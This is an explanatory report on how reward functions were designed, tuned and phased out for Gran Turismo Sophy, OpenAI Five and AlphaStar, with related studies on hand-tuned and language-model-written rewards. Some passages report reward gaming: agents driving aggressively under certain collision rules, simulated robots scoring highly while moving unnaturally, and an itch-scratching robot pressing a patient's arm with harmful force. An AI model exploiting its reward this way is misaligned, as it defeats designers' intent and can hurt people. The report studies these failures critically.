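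Sophy 2.0 became a permanent part of the game that November. It could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks, and Sony AI (2023) named sportsmanship as one of its aims for players of all levels. The wider range of cars made collisions harder to judge, because different cars interact in different ways. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), the researcher Alisa Devlic says the agent again became more aggressive as the team tried to define collisions more precisely. The team improved it by changing the number and starting positions of the cars in training and adjusting the sportsmanship rewards for crowded conditions. They also rejected agents that exceeded a set number of collisions in test races.

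Ordinary players also did things Sophy had never encountered in training. Patrick MacAlpine, another researcher on the project, says it could respond by veering off the road. The team saved such moments and had Sophy practice on them. With a deadline approaching, they also limited how many cars Sophy had to consider at once, because it sometimes spun out when it saw four or more ahead.

Despite these difficulties, Sony AI continued to assign blame for collisions. Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the reward function for a recent version of Sophy as having a fixed penalty for any collision and a more complicated one based on an estimate of who was at fault. The reward used on Sarthe in 2021 had the same combination, with the general penalty as a backup for the judgement of fault.

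The camera-based agent of 2025 loses reward for any contact with another car, regardless of fault. Each step of contact subtracts 6 plus half the square of the difference in speed, and each metre gained on a rival adds 3. One step of gentle contact therefore cancels the bonus for gaining two metres. When the researchers chose which saved version of the agent to test, they accepted only those that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion had in his worst race. Even so, the version they chose for Sarthe usually had more contact than the champion. They attribute this to chance differences at the first corner, where most of the collisions happened.

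Time in contact is easy to measure, but it doesn't distinguish a driver who gets hit from one who hits another car. Ma and colleagues used it together with time off the track as a stand-in for sportsmanship, and note that human experts usually judge sportsmanship for the versions that players race. They set the limit for each measure at the worst value among five Sophy agents. All ten final agents stayed within the limits when a person commented on the agents between rounds of reward design, but only three of ten did when a language model gave the comments instead.

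People don't fully agree on what good racing is. Ma and colleagues showed pairs of agents to ten people who knew the game and asked which agent did better at winning races while showing good sportsmanship. On average, any two raters gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Some of the disagreement may have been about speed rather than sportsmanship, since the question covered both. But if people disagree about sportsmanship too, no single reward function can match everyone's idea of fair racing.

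The announcements of the latest releases give less detail. When it announced version 2.1 in March 2025, Sony AI (2025) said it had trained Sophy to show "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament". Version 3.0 followed that December as part of a paid add-on. Gran Turismo's *Real Racing Is Here! New Paid "Power Pack" DLC* (2025) promises "relentless, tail-to-nose battles" and the most authentic AI behavior so far, but does not mention etiquette. In a July 2026 retrospective, Sony AI calls sportsmanship the project's hardest problem. None of these announcements gives a collision or penalty rate, so there is no public measure of whether the Sophy that players now race is fairer than the one that faced the champions in 2021.

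## How did the teams choose and revise their reward weights?

OpenAI decided what to reward at the start of its Dota 2 project and changed little afterwards. Sony AI tuned Sophy's weights by hand for each track, then chose which policies to race using criteria beyond the reward function. Neither team searched systematically for the best weights. Controlled studies suggest that when designers tune a reward by trial and error, the result often suits only the algorithm and settings they used.

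### One reward for ten months

Berner and colleagues wrote OpenAI Five's reward function once, based on team members' familiarity with Dota 2. They report only "minor tweaks" when the game's version changed, and say their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well.

"Set once" describes OpenAI's list of rewarded events better than it describes the weights. OpenAI added the lane penalty partway through the project and lowered some intermediate rewards between its two matches at The International in August 2018. It classed improvements to the reward weights as minor and left them out of its published log of major changes, so outsiders can't tell how many weights changed, when, or by how much.

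The OpenAI Five team tracked the agent's progress by its TrueSkill rating. Dedicated computers played the latest version against reference agents of known strength and produced a new rating about every two hours, after 750 games. Only wins and losses affected the rating, so it gave the team a measure of success that was separate from the shaped reward. But the rating was too coarse for fine-tuning, because a win rate measured over 750 games has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of a small change in one weight. The ratings also favored newer agents, because older ones played on a version of the game they had not trained on.

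### Surgery on a trained network

OpenAI kept training one agent while the game, the code and the network changed. To do this, it used a method that Berner and colleagues call *surgery*, which converts a trained network into one with a different shape that plays just as well, so that training can continue. The team performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months.

In October 2018, for example, the team gave the agent information about when Roshan would reappear. Suppose that one unit in the old network computes

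y = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂

from two existing inputs. Surgery adds the new input, x₃, with a weight of zero:

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0 × x₃

The output is the same as before, whatever the value of x₃, so the agent loses no skill. If x₃ is useful, training moves its weight away from zero. To add internal units, the team gave them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so they had no effect on the rest of the network at first.

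This trick failed when the team doubled the size of the network's memory, because the memory feeds back into itself. Random new connections would have disturbed the agent's play, and zeros would have kept all the new units identical. The team instead used small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating.

OpenAI handled changes to the game's rules or the agent's available actions differently. When the team first let the agent decide when to buy a dead hero back, the agent made worse decisions than the script it replaced. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buybacks. The team solved this by introducing such changes in a few games at first and slowly increasing the share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and increased the share more slowly.

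Changing a reward weight doesn't require changing the network's shape, because the policy doesn't take the reward as an input. The agent plays as it did until training shifts it toward the new reward. At first, its value function still predicts rewards under the old reward weights.

Surgery let OpenAI make late changes, such as moving to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against Team OG, when there was no time to train a new agent. But with only a single continuous run, nobody can tell how much of the agent's improvement after a change in the reward would have happened without it.

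### The cost of testing each weight

A proper test would train two agents from scratch that differ in one reward weight. This would have taken a lot of time and computation. OpenAI trained an agent called Rerun from scratch in 2019, which took two months and about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40.

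Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so the designers could fix the reward for winning and vary the other 20. Testing one alternative value for each would take 20 runs like Rerun, or about four times the computation used to train the agent that beat Team OG. These tests would not measure how the weights interact. For instance, the best penalty for a kill depends on the rewards for gold and experience.

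Berner and colleagues say that testing hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) in separate runs would have taken too much computation. They don't mention reward weights by name, but a full-scale test of a weight would have taken just as much. Instead of running separate tests, they waited for progress to level off, changed a setting in the main run, and kept or reversed the change depending on the result. They don't claim that the final settings were the best ones.

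The OpenAI Five team also ran smaller experiments, which lasted about a week at one-eighth of Rerun's scale. One removed all the extra rewards together, and another removed the lane penalty, the only reward-table entry the team reports testing by itself. These runs were too short to show whether a weight matters at expert level.

In the last few days before The International, the OpenAI Five team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers" and concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is not the best way to choose such settings.

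### How Sony chose which Sophy to race

Sony AI could test a new reward much faster because it trained each racing agent for 7 to 12 days, using 21 PlayStations. Between the July and October 2021 matches, the team had time for roughly 9 to 15 consecutive runs, and more if it ran several at once. Wurman and colleagues describe the reward as a "hand-tuned linear combination" of its terms. They publish the final weights for each track, but not the values they tried and rejected.

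Tuning the reward did not settle which agent would race. Even after an agent stopped improving overall, its skills kept fluctuating as training continued. One saved policy might be slightly better at passing in a slipstream and slightly worse in a chicane than the policy saved before it. The team therefore saved policies at regular intervals and narrowed down the thousands that resulted in five steps:

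1. Each policy drove one race against other AI agents. The team compared lap times, collisions and other measures, and kept a smaller set of candidates.
2. The candidates went through an "n-athlon", a fixed series of tests of lap speed and of particular skills, such as starting a race and using the slipstream. The team combined the scores in one ranked spreadsheet.
3. A committee studied the spreadsheet, charts and videos, and picked a few policies that looked the most competitive and the best behaved.
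4. Every pair of these policies met in a series of races, scored by the points system of the real event. The committee chose the ones most likely to beat the humans with few penalties.
5. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists, and their opinions influenced the final choice.

The reward function left out several of these standards. Sophy earned no reward for its finishing position, but the fourth step scored it on that. No reward term measured whether a human driver found Sophy's behavior acceptable, but the committee and the test drivers could reject a policy for that reason alone. The selection process thus let the designers account for some of the goals they could not write as a formula.

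Selection can have a large effect when there are many candidates. If policies were independent and some quality followed a bell curve across them, the best of 10 would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The real gain would have been smaller, because policies saved close together in training resemble each other and a single race is a noisy test. The later rounds reduced the effect of noise, because a policy that had been lucky once had to do well again.

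But the team could only select from behavior that training had already produced. When the agents trained under the failed blame rules drove too aggressively, the team had to change the rewards and train new agents.

At Sarthe, the Gran Turismo Sophy team combined two policies in one race, with the gentler one driving the crowded first 2,100 metres. This meant the team didn't have to find a single policy that was best both at the start and afterwards. A hand-written rule outside the reward function switched between the two.

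### What DeepMind disclosed about AlphaStar

For AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues report what the pseudo-rewards measure, that each type is active with a probability of 25%, and how much adding z raised the agent's rating. Their experiment on human data supports using human strategies in training, but it only adds or removes whole components. It does not compare 25% with other rates or test heavier and lighter pseudo-rewards, so it gives no evidence that DeepMind balanced the rewards well.

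### Does tuning by hand overfit?

Rewards are usually designed by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars. When asked, eight of the research teams described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well enough. Only one of the ten publications fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. OpenAI and Sony AI published much more about their rewards than was normal.

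In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether this practice can produce a reward function that *overfits*, meaning that it performs better than an alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer used but worse across a wider range of them. One of the researchers, Peter Stone, had also worked on Sophy.

The study used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The agent's true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

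The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such functions, ranked the functions by the agents' true scores, and repeated this with different discount factors. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were barely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. A function that beat another at γ = 0.99 had only about a 54% chance of beating it at γ = 0.8.

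One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent about 94,000 steps not hungry when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm also changed the rankings of reward functions substantially. The two most similar rankings, from the related algorithms PPO and A2C, had a correlation of only 0.25.

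These figures probably overstate the problem for reward functions written by experts. The researchers built the 5,196 functions mechanically and removed only those that obviously encoded the wrong goal, so the rankings include many that no expert would propose. They also averaged each score over just ten training runs, and chance variation between runs lowers the correlation.

Their second experiment gave 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could in the same world. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All but one shaped the reward, although the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone.

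Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that with at least one of three standard algorithms, a reward they had tried earlier did much better than the one they submitted. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000. This is a lenient test for overfitting, since any earlier reward could meet it with any of the three algorithms.

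Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners, mainly because they scored each state by how good it seemed without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at almost every step, even though the ranking of the states looks sensible.

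OpenAI's designers started in a similar way, by rewarding things that players generally agree are good. They also checked how the rewards added up, which is why kills and last hits have negative weights.

The overfitting result is relevant to OpenAI Five because its horizon rose from about one minute to 14 while its reward stayed nearly the same. Weights that suited a one-minute horizon could have been poor at 14 minutes. However, Rerun overtook the original agent while using horizons of only three to six minutes, so the reward evidently worked over a range of horizons, although different weights might have worked better at each.

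Sony deliberately tuned the reward weights for each track, which does no harm if the agent races only on that track. The greater risk is that the tuning biases conclusions about the learning algorithm. Wurman and colleagues report that Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap time on Maggiore without their improvement to a standard algorithm. The improvement makes the agent predict a range of possible future rewards instead of only the average. If they tuned the weights while using the improved algorithm, they tested the standard one with weights chosen for a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison can make a component look more useful than it is.

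### Rewards written by a language model

Sony AI has since tried to automate the work. Ma and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, a one-line goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It also received a commented list of the variables it could use, such as the cars' positions, but not the game's code. The system then repeated the same cycle four times:

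1. The language model wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms, and chose the weights.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier judgements of which agents drove better.
3. The system trained an agent with each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared every pair of agents using video and data from their races, and a ranking formula picked the winner.
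5. One of the researchers watched the winner and wrote comments, which went back to the first model along with the winning reward function.

A final agent then trained for the full time. One search used about five times as much training as a single Sophy agent, which trains for around ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations.

The table compares ten searches by the full system with ten by each of two simpler versions. An agent counts as beating Sophy if it finished higher than Sophy on average against the game's built-in drivers.

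| Version | Agents within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | Agents that beat Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the leading car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

Sophy's average distance was 318 metres. An experienced human player, who ranked in the top 5% but was not a champion, averaged 549 metres. The distances somewhat overstate how well the automated system performs, because they come from the best of ten searches.

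The second model agreed with human raters 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among the raters. With video alone, this fell to 63%, so the model depended heavily on the numerical race data. The filter in step 2 probably contributed little. It used a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that checks whether a reward function prefers the same behavior as a person. Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 earlier comparisons to predict much better than chance, but a whole search collected only 40.

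The language model's reward functions usually had sensible terms but poor weights. All 200 the researchers analyzed included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 58.5% also rewarded the agent for gaining places. Changing only the weights could make nearly any of them agree almost perfectly with the best one on a sample of recorded driving. The researchers then retrained two poor agents with corrected weights. One improved, but the other gained places and also collided more. Close agreement on recorded driving evidently does not guarantee good behavior once the agent exploits the remaining differences.

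The study used one car and one track, and no agent raced against human champions. It reduced human work, but someone still had to name and explain the variables and comment on the agents.

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a broader test, which compared automated methods on simulated robots. It tested 30 features of the methods' design, such as showing the model its earlier attempts, and only four clearly helped. It also compared revising a reward with writing many at once. With a total of 16 reward functions, the two approaches did about equally well on seven of ten robot-arm tasks, and revision did better on the other three. So OpenAI's approach of choosing a reward once need not be worse when the task is forgiving, though these tasks are all much shorter than a game of Dota 2.

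Revision did not bring the rewards closer to those human experts had written for the same tasks, and closeness to the expert version did not predict success. The same was true of a version of Sony's method, which matches what Ma and colleagues found in racing. The experiments used a fixed learning algorithm for each set of tasks, so they don't show whether automated rewards can overfit to the algorithm as hand-tuned ones can.

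Some policies also scored well while behaving badly. Two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoid robots meant to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the maximum on the experts' own reward, and the two researchers judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

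## Were the extra rewards phased out in favour of winning?

None of the three projects reports phasing out its extra rewards so that the agent finished training on wins and losses alone, as designers sometimes do. OpenAI's accounts of OpenAI Five don't mention removing the extra rewards. AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards were on in some games and off in others, and Gran Turismo Sophy had no reward for winning. OpenAI did make distant wins count for more as training went on, but did so by lengthening the agent's horizon.

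The usual way to phase out a shaped reward is to mix it with the reward for winning:

reward = α × (shaped reward) + (1 − α) × (reward for winning)

The designers start training with α at 1 and lower it to 0 over a set period, a gradual change known as *annealing*. The balance between the two rewards depends on the ratio α/(1 − α), which is 9 when α is 0.9, 1 when α is 0.5, and one-ninth when α is 0.1.

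In theory, potential-based shaping rewards do not need to be phased out, because they never change which policy is best. Most of OpenAI Five's extra rewards were not potential-based, so removing them could have changed the best way for the agent to play.

### Wrestlers that stopped earning points for standing

OpenAI had already tried the method in simpler games. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to compete one against one in a 3D world. Two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, later set the research direction for OpenAI Five.

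In the sumo game, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner receives 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both receive −1,000 for a draw. An untrained humanoid can't stand up, so Bansal and colleagues also gave it a reward at every step. At each step it gained 5 if it was upright or lost 5 if it was down, and it also lost points for effort, hard impacts and distance from the center of the ring.

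The weight on the step-by-step reward, α, fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 rounds in a penalty-kick game. Each round used about 410,000 steps of experience. The agents typically received the step-by-step reward for only 10% to 15% of their training and spent the rest on the competition alone.

A simplified calculation shows how this changes the agent's priorities. Suppose a humanoid can either attack at once and settle the bout, or stand still for 500 steps and draw. The table uses the published discount factor of 0.995 and ignores the deductions.

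| Training round | α | Standing, per step | Winning | Chance of success needed to make attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 100 | Never worthwhile |
| 250 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 500 | 92% |
| 375 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 750 | 61% |
| 450 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 900 | 51% |
| 500 onward | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 46% |

Early in training, the humanoid should just stand, which is what the designers want it to learn. By the end, it should attack even if it is slightly more likely to lose than to win, because a draw is as bad as a loss.

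Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received the full step-by-step reward throughout training, plus the full reward for winning. In the calculation above, such an agent would always need a 92% chance of success. The trained agents learned to stand and move toward the center of the ring, but did little else. In the penalty-kick game, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. The agents with the annealed reward needed less experience to learn, and they clearly beat these agents in both games, over 800 matches at each of several points in training.

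This is good evidence that leaving a shaped reward in place can hold an agent back, but the comparison put the shaped rewards at a disadvantage, because the researchers took them from earlier work on walking and did not tune their weights. A much smaller permanent reward for standing might have done little harm, but the researchers report no test of one. OpenAI Five's designers had at least tried to balance their rewards, for example by lowering the total for a kill.

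Even the final reward in the penalty-kick game included bonuses for things other than winning. A successful defender earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

Berner and colleagues say that in practice they maximized a reward that included the additional signals, and they describe no schedule for removing them. The clearest evidence that the signals stayed comes from Rerun. During that run, they changed only four key training settings, none of which is a weight in the reward table: the learning rate, the bonus for varied actions, team spirit and the horizon.

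In April 2019, days after OpenAI Five beat Team OG, someone asked in a public question session on Reddit whether it would be better to reward the agent only for winning and losing. An OpenAI team member posting as nadipity replied that OpenAI had tried this in one-against-one games with some success but "haven't attempted it with 5v5". The small win-only experiment in the later paper either came after this reply or was unknown to nadipity. Either way, the reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent that beat Team OG was trained only on winning in its final stage.

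OpenAI's other posts give no sign of an exception. After the defeats of August 2018, OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) listed what the agent still needed: more training, bug fixes and the removal of the last hand-written rules. Earlier that month, a post reporting a win over a team of strong players (OpenAI, 2018) covered six major revisions of the system without mentioning the removal of any reward. In April 2019, OpenAI credited the agent's improvement since August to longer training and reported that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. So the agent became far better at winning while still earning the extra rewards.

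A few changes reduced the influence of particular rewards. OpenAI lowered some of them in August 2018, and raising team spirit made a hero's own gold count for less relative to a win. The lane penalty and the time factor don't count as phasing out, because both reset at the start of every training game.

The permanent rewards may have affected how the agent treated barracks. Each lane has two, one for creeps that fight at close range (melee) and one for creeps that shoot. When asked what had been unexpectedly hard for the agent to learn, nadipity's colleague FakePsyho included destroying the melee barracks rather than the ranged one. The reward table gives 6 for either building, so the agent could learn the difference only from what happened afterward. Under a win-only reward, only those later effects would have mattered. FakePsyho acknowledged that the humans might be wrong about which barracks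 is better, and that bugs probably caused some of the agent's difficulties.

### AlphaStar and Sophy

Throughout reinforcement learning, AlphaStar received a reward based on whether it won or lost. Each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues wanted human ways of playing to "continue to be explored throughout training", and phasing out the pseudo-rewards would have worked against that.

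Giving a reward in only some games can have much the same effect as lowering its weight. If an agent can't tell which games include a bonus, the full bonus in a quarter of games gives it the same average incentive as a quarter of the bonus in every game. AlphaStar could often tell from the human strategy in its input, so it could ignore the bonus in other games. Even in those games, it faced the penalty for straying from human habits, so it never trained on the result alone.

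Wurman and colleagues gave Sophy one set of hand-tuned reward weights for each track. Multiplying all of those rewards and penalties by a factor α that fell to zero would have left the agent with no reward. They used finishing position after training instead, when they chose which saved policies to race.

| Agent | What happened to the extra rewards | Reward for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers | Fell to zero early in training | Rose from zero to full weight |
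| OpenAI Five | No removal reported; some weights lowered | Present throughout |
| AlphaStar | Active in some games, alongside a lasting penalty for straying from human play | Present throughout, without discounting |
| Sophy | Fixed weights for each track | None |

Another option is to leave the extra rewards out from the start, as Straka and colleagues did with their final Generals.io agent. That avoids changing the objective during training, but the agent has to learn its first skills from wins and losses.

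### A longer horizon gives more weight to distant wins

OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840 seconds over its main training run. An earlier run, which OpenAI described in June 2018, had raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, increasing the time it takes a future reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest such time in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI Five used, was half a second.

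Discounting reduces the value of winning more than that of gold or towers, because the win comes at the end of the game and the other rewards come along the way. A longer horizon therefore raises the value of winning relative to those rewards, even though the weights in the reward table stay the same.

Suppose a hero at minute 20 can either collect some gold or raise its team's chance of winning at minute 30 by ten percentage points. Winning earns a reward of 5 and losing earns −5, so this increase is worth 1 at the end of the game. The last column shows how much gold would be worth the same to the hero at minute 20, if team spirit is 0 and the gold has no effect on the result.

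| Horizon | When OpenAI used it | Value kept by a win 1 minute away | Value kept by a win 10 minutes away | Equivalent gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Start of OpenAI Five | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1 |
| 180 seconds | Start of Rerun | 72% | 4% | 16 |
| 360 seconds | End of Rerun | 85% | 19% | 87 |
| 840 seconds | End of OpenAI Five | 93% | 49% | 227 |

With the shortest horizon, the hero should take even one unit of gold over the better chance of winning, while with the longest it should give up more than 200 units for that chance. The gap would be smaller in a real game, because whatever improves a team's chances usually also brings it gold and towers sooner.

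Berner and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on an agent that was already skilled, because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. They had trained this agent with a horizon of 180 seconds. They then continued training several copies of it, each with a different horizon, including one at 180 seconds for comparison. Copies with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank toward the top of that range.

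Rerun's horizon also rose, from 180 to 360 seconds, starting on day 20 of training. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 840, but Rerun caught up with the original agent first. Berner and colleagues concluded that the increase from 360 to 840 had not been important in the end. It might still have helped Rerun improve further, because its rating was still rising when they stopped training.

The team saw some signs of patience in the agent's play. In the Reddit session, nadipity's colleague FakePsyho said the agent had learned more easily than expected to move heroes around the map early in the game, which costs them reward at first. Another colleague, jonathanraiman, said that in preliminary checks the agent committed to particular towers and other objectives 60 to 90 seconds ahead. That is much shorter than 14 minutes, but an agent can value distant results without a specific plan for reaching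 them.

Lengthening the horizon is no substitute for removing the extra rewards, and it can even make some of them more tempting. At minute 30, a team with the 840-second horizon earns more by destroying a barracks before the ancient, as in the earlier example. With a horizon of 180 seconds, each hero would lose about 1.8 by delaying the win a minute, more than the 1.3 gained for the barracks, so the team should finish the game. A longer horizon gives an agent more incentive to work toward a distant win, but the agent also loses less by postponing an easy one. Removing the reward for the barracks would remove this reason to delay at either horizon.

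### What could go wrong when the rewards disappear

Removing the extra rewards suddenly would leave the agent's value function predicting rewards that no longer exist. Suppose the function predicts a reward of 3 for an attack that is about to bring down a tower. If the tower now earns nothing, the result is 3 lower than predicted, so training discourages the attack even if it made a win more likely. The value function would eventually adjust, but the agent might have lost useful behaviour by then.

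When OpenAI restarted training after surgery on the network, Berner and colleagues set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could settle. Such a pause would not fix the value function after a change of reward, because the value function can correct its predictions only by learning. A gradual change would be safer. The team could have slowly raised the share of win-only games, as it did when introducing new game features.

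Removing the rewards could also make an agent forget skills those rewards had maintained. The wrestlers, however, did not forget how to stand. Bansal and colleagues put a trained sumo agent in a simulated wind without an opponent. In the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk. In the strongest wind, it averaged 123 steps and the walking agent 95. Early in training, the sumo agent had stopped earning points for standing, but it still had to keep its balance because a wrestler that falls over loses the bout.

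A missed last hit in Dota 2 rarely decides the game. If last-hitting had no reward of its own, only its weak correlation with winning would reinforce it, and noise in the training updates could gradually erode the skill. The small win-only agent's poor openings suggest that early-game skills would be most at risk, although that agent never had extra rewards to help it learn them.

If the extra rewards disappear too soon, the agent may have nothing left to learn from. In one of Bansal and colleagues' games, two agents race to opposite goals, and both receive −1,000 if neither arrives. Two agents that can't yet walk would get that same result whatever they did, which is why the researchers found the early rewards crucial. In Dota 2, by contrast, a completed game always has a winner, which helps explain how OpenAI's agent rewarded only for winning could learn from scratch.

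When only the result is rewarded, the choice of opponents also matters more. When Bansal and colleagues trained agents only against the latest version of their opponent, one agent sometimes pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Mixing in older versions helped. In a tournament between humanoid wrestlers trained in different ways, those that had trained only against the latest version won 25% of their bouts, while those whose opponents came from the most recent half of training won 63%.

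The OpenAI Five team also had a practical reason to avoid changing the agent's aim late in training. nadipity's colleague suchenzang said training had been unstable in the weeks before the match against Team OG, and runs slowly went wrong for reasons the team did not fully understand. At the last minute, the team undid many recent changes and restarted from an earlier copy of the agent.
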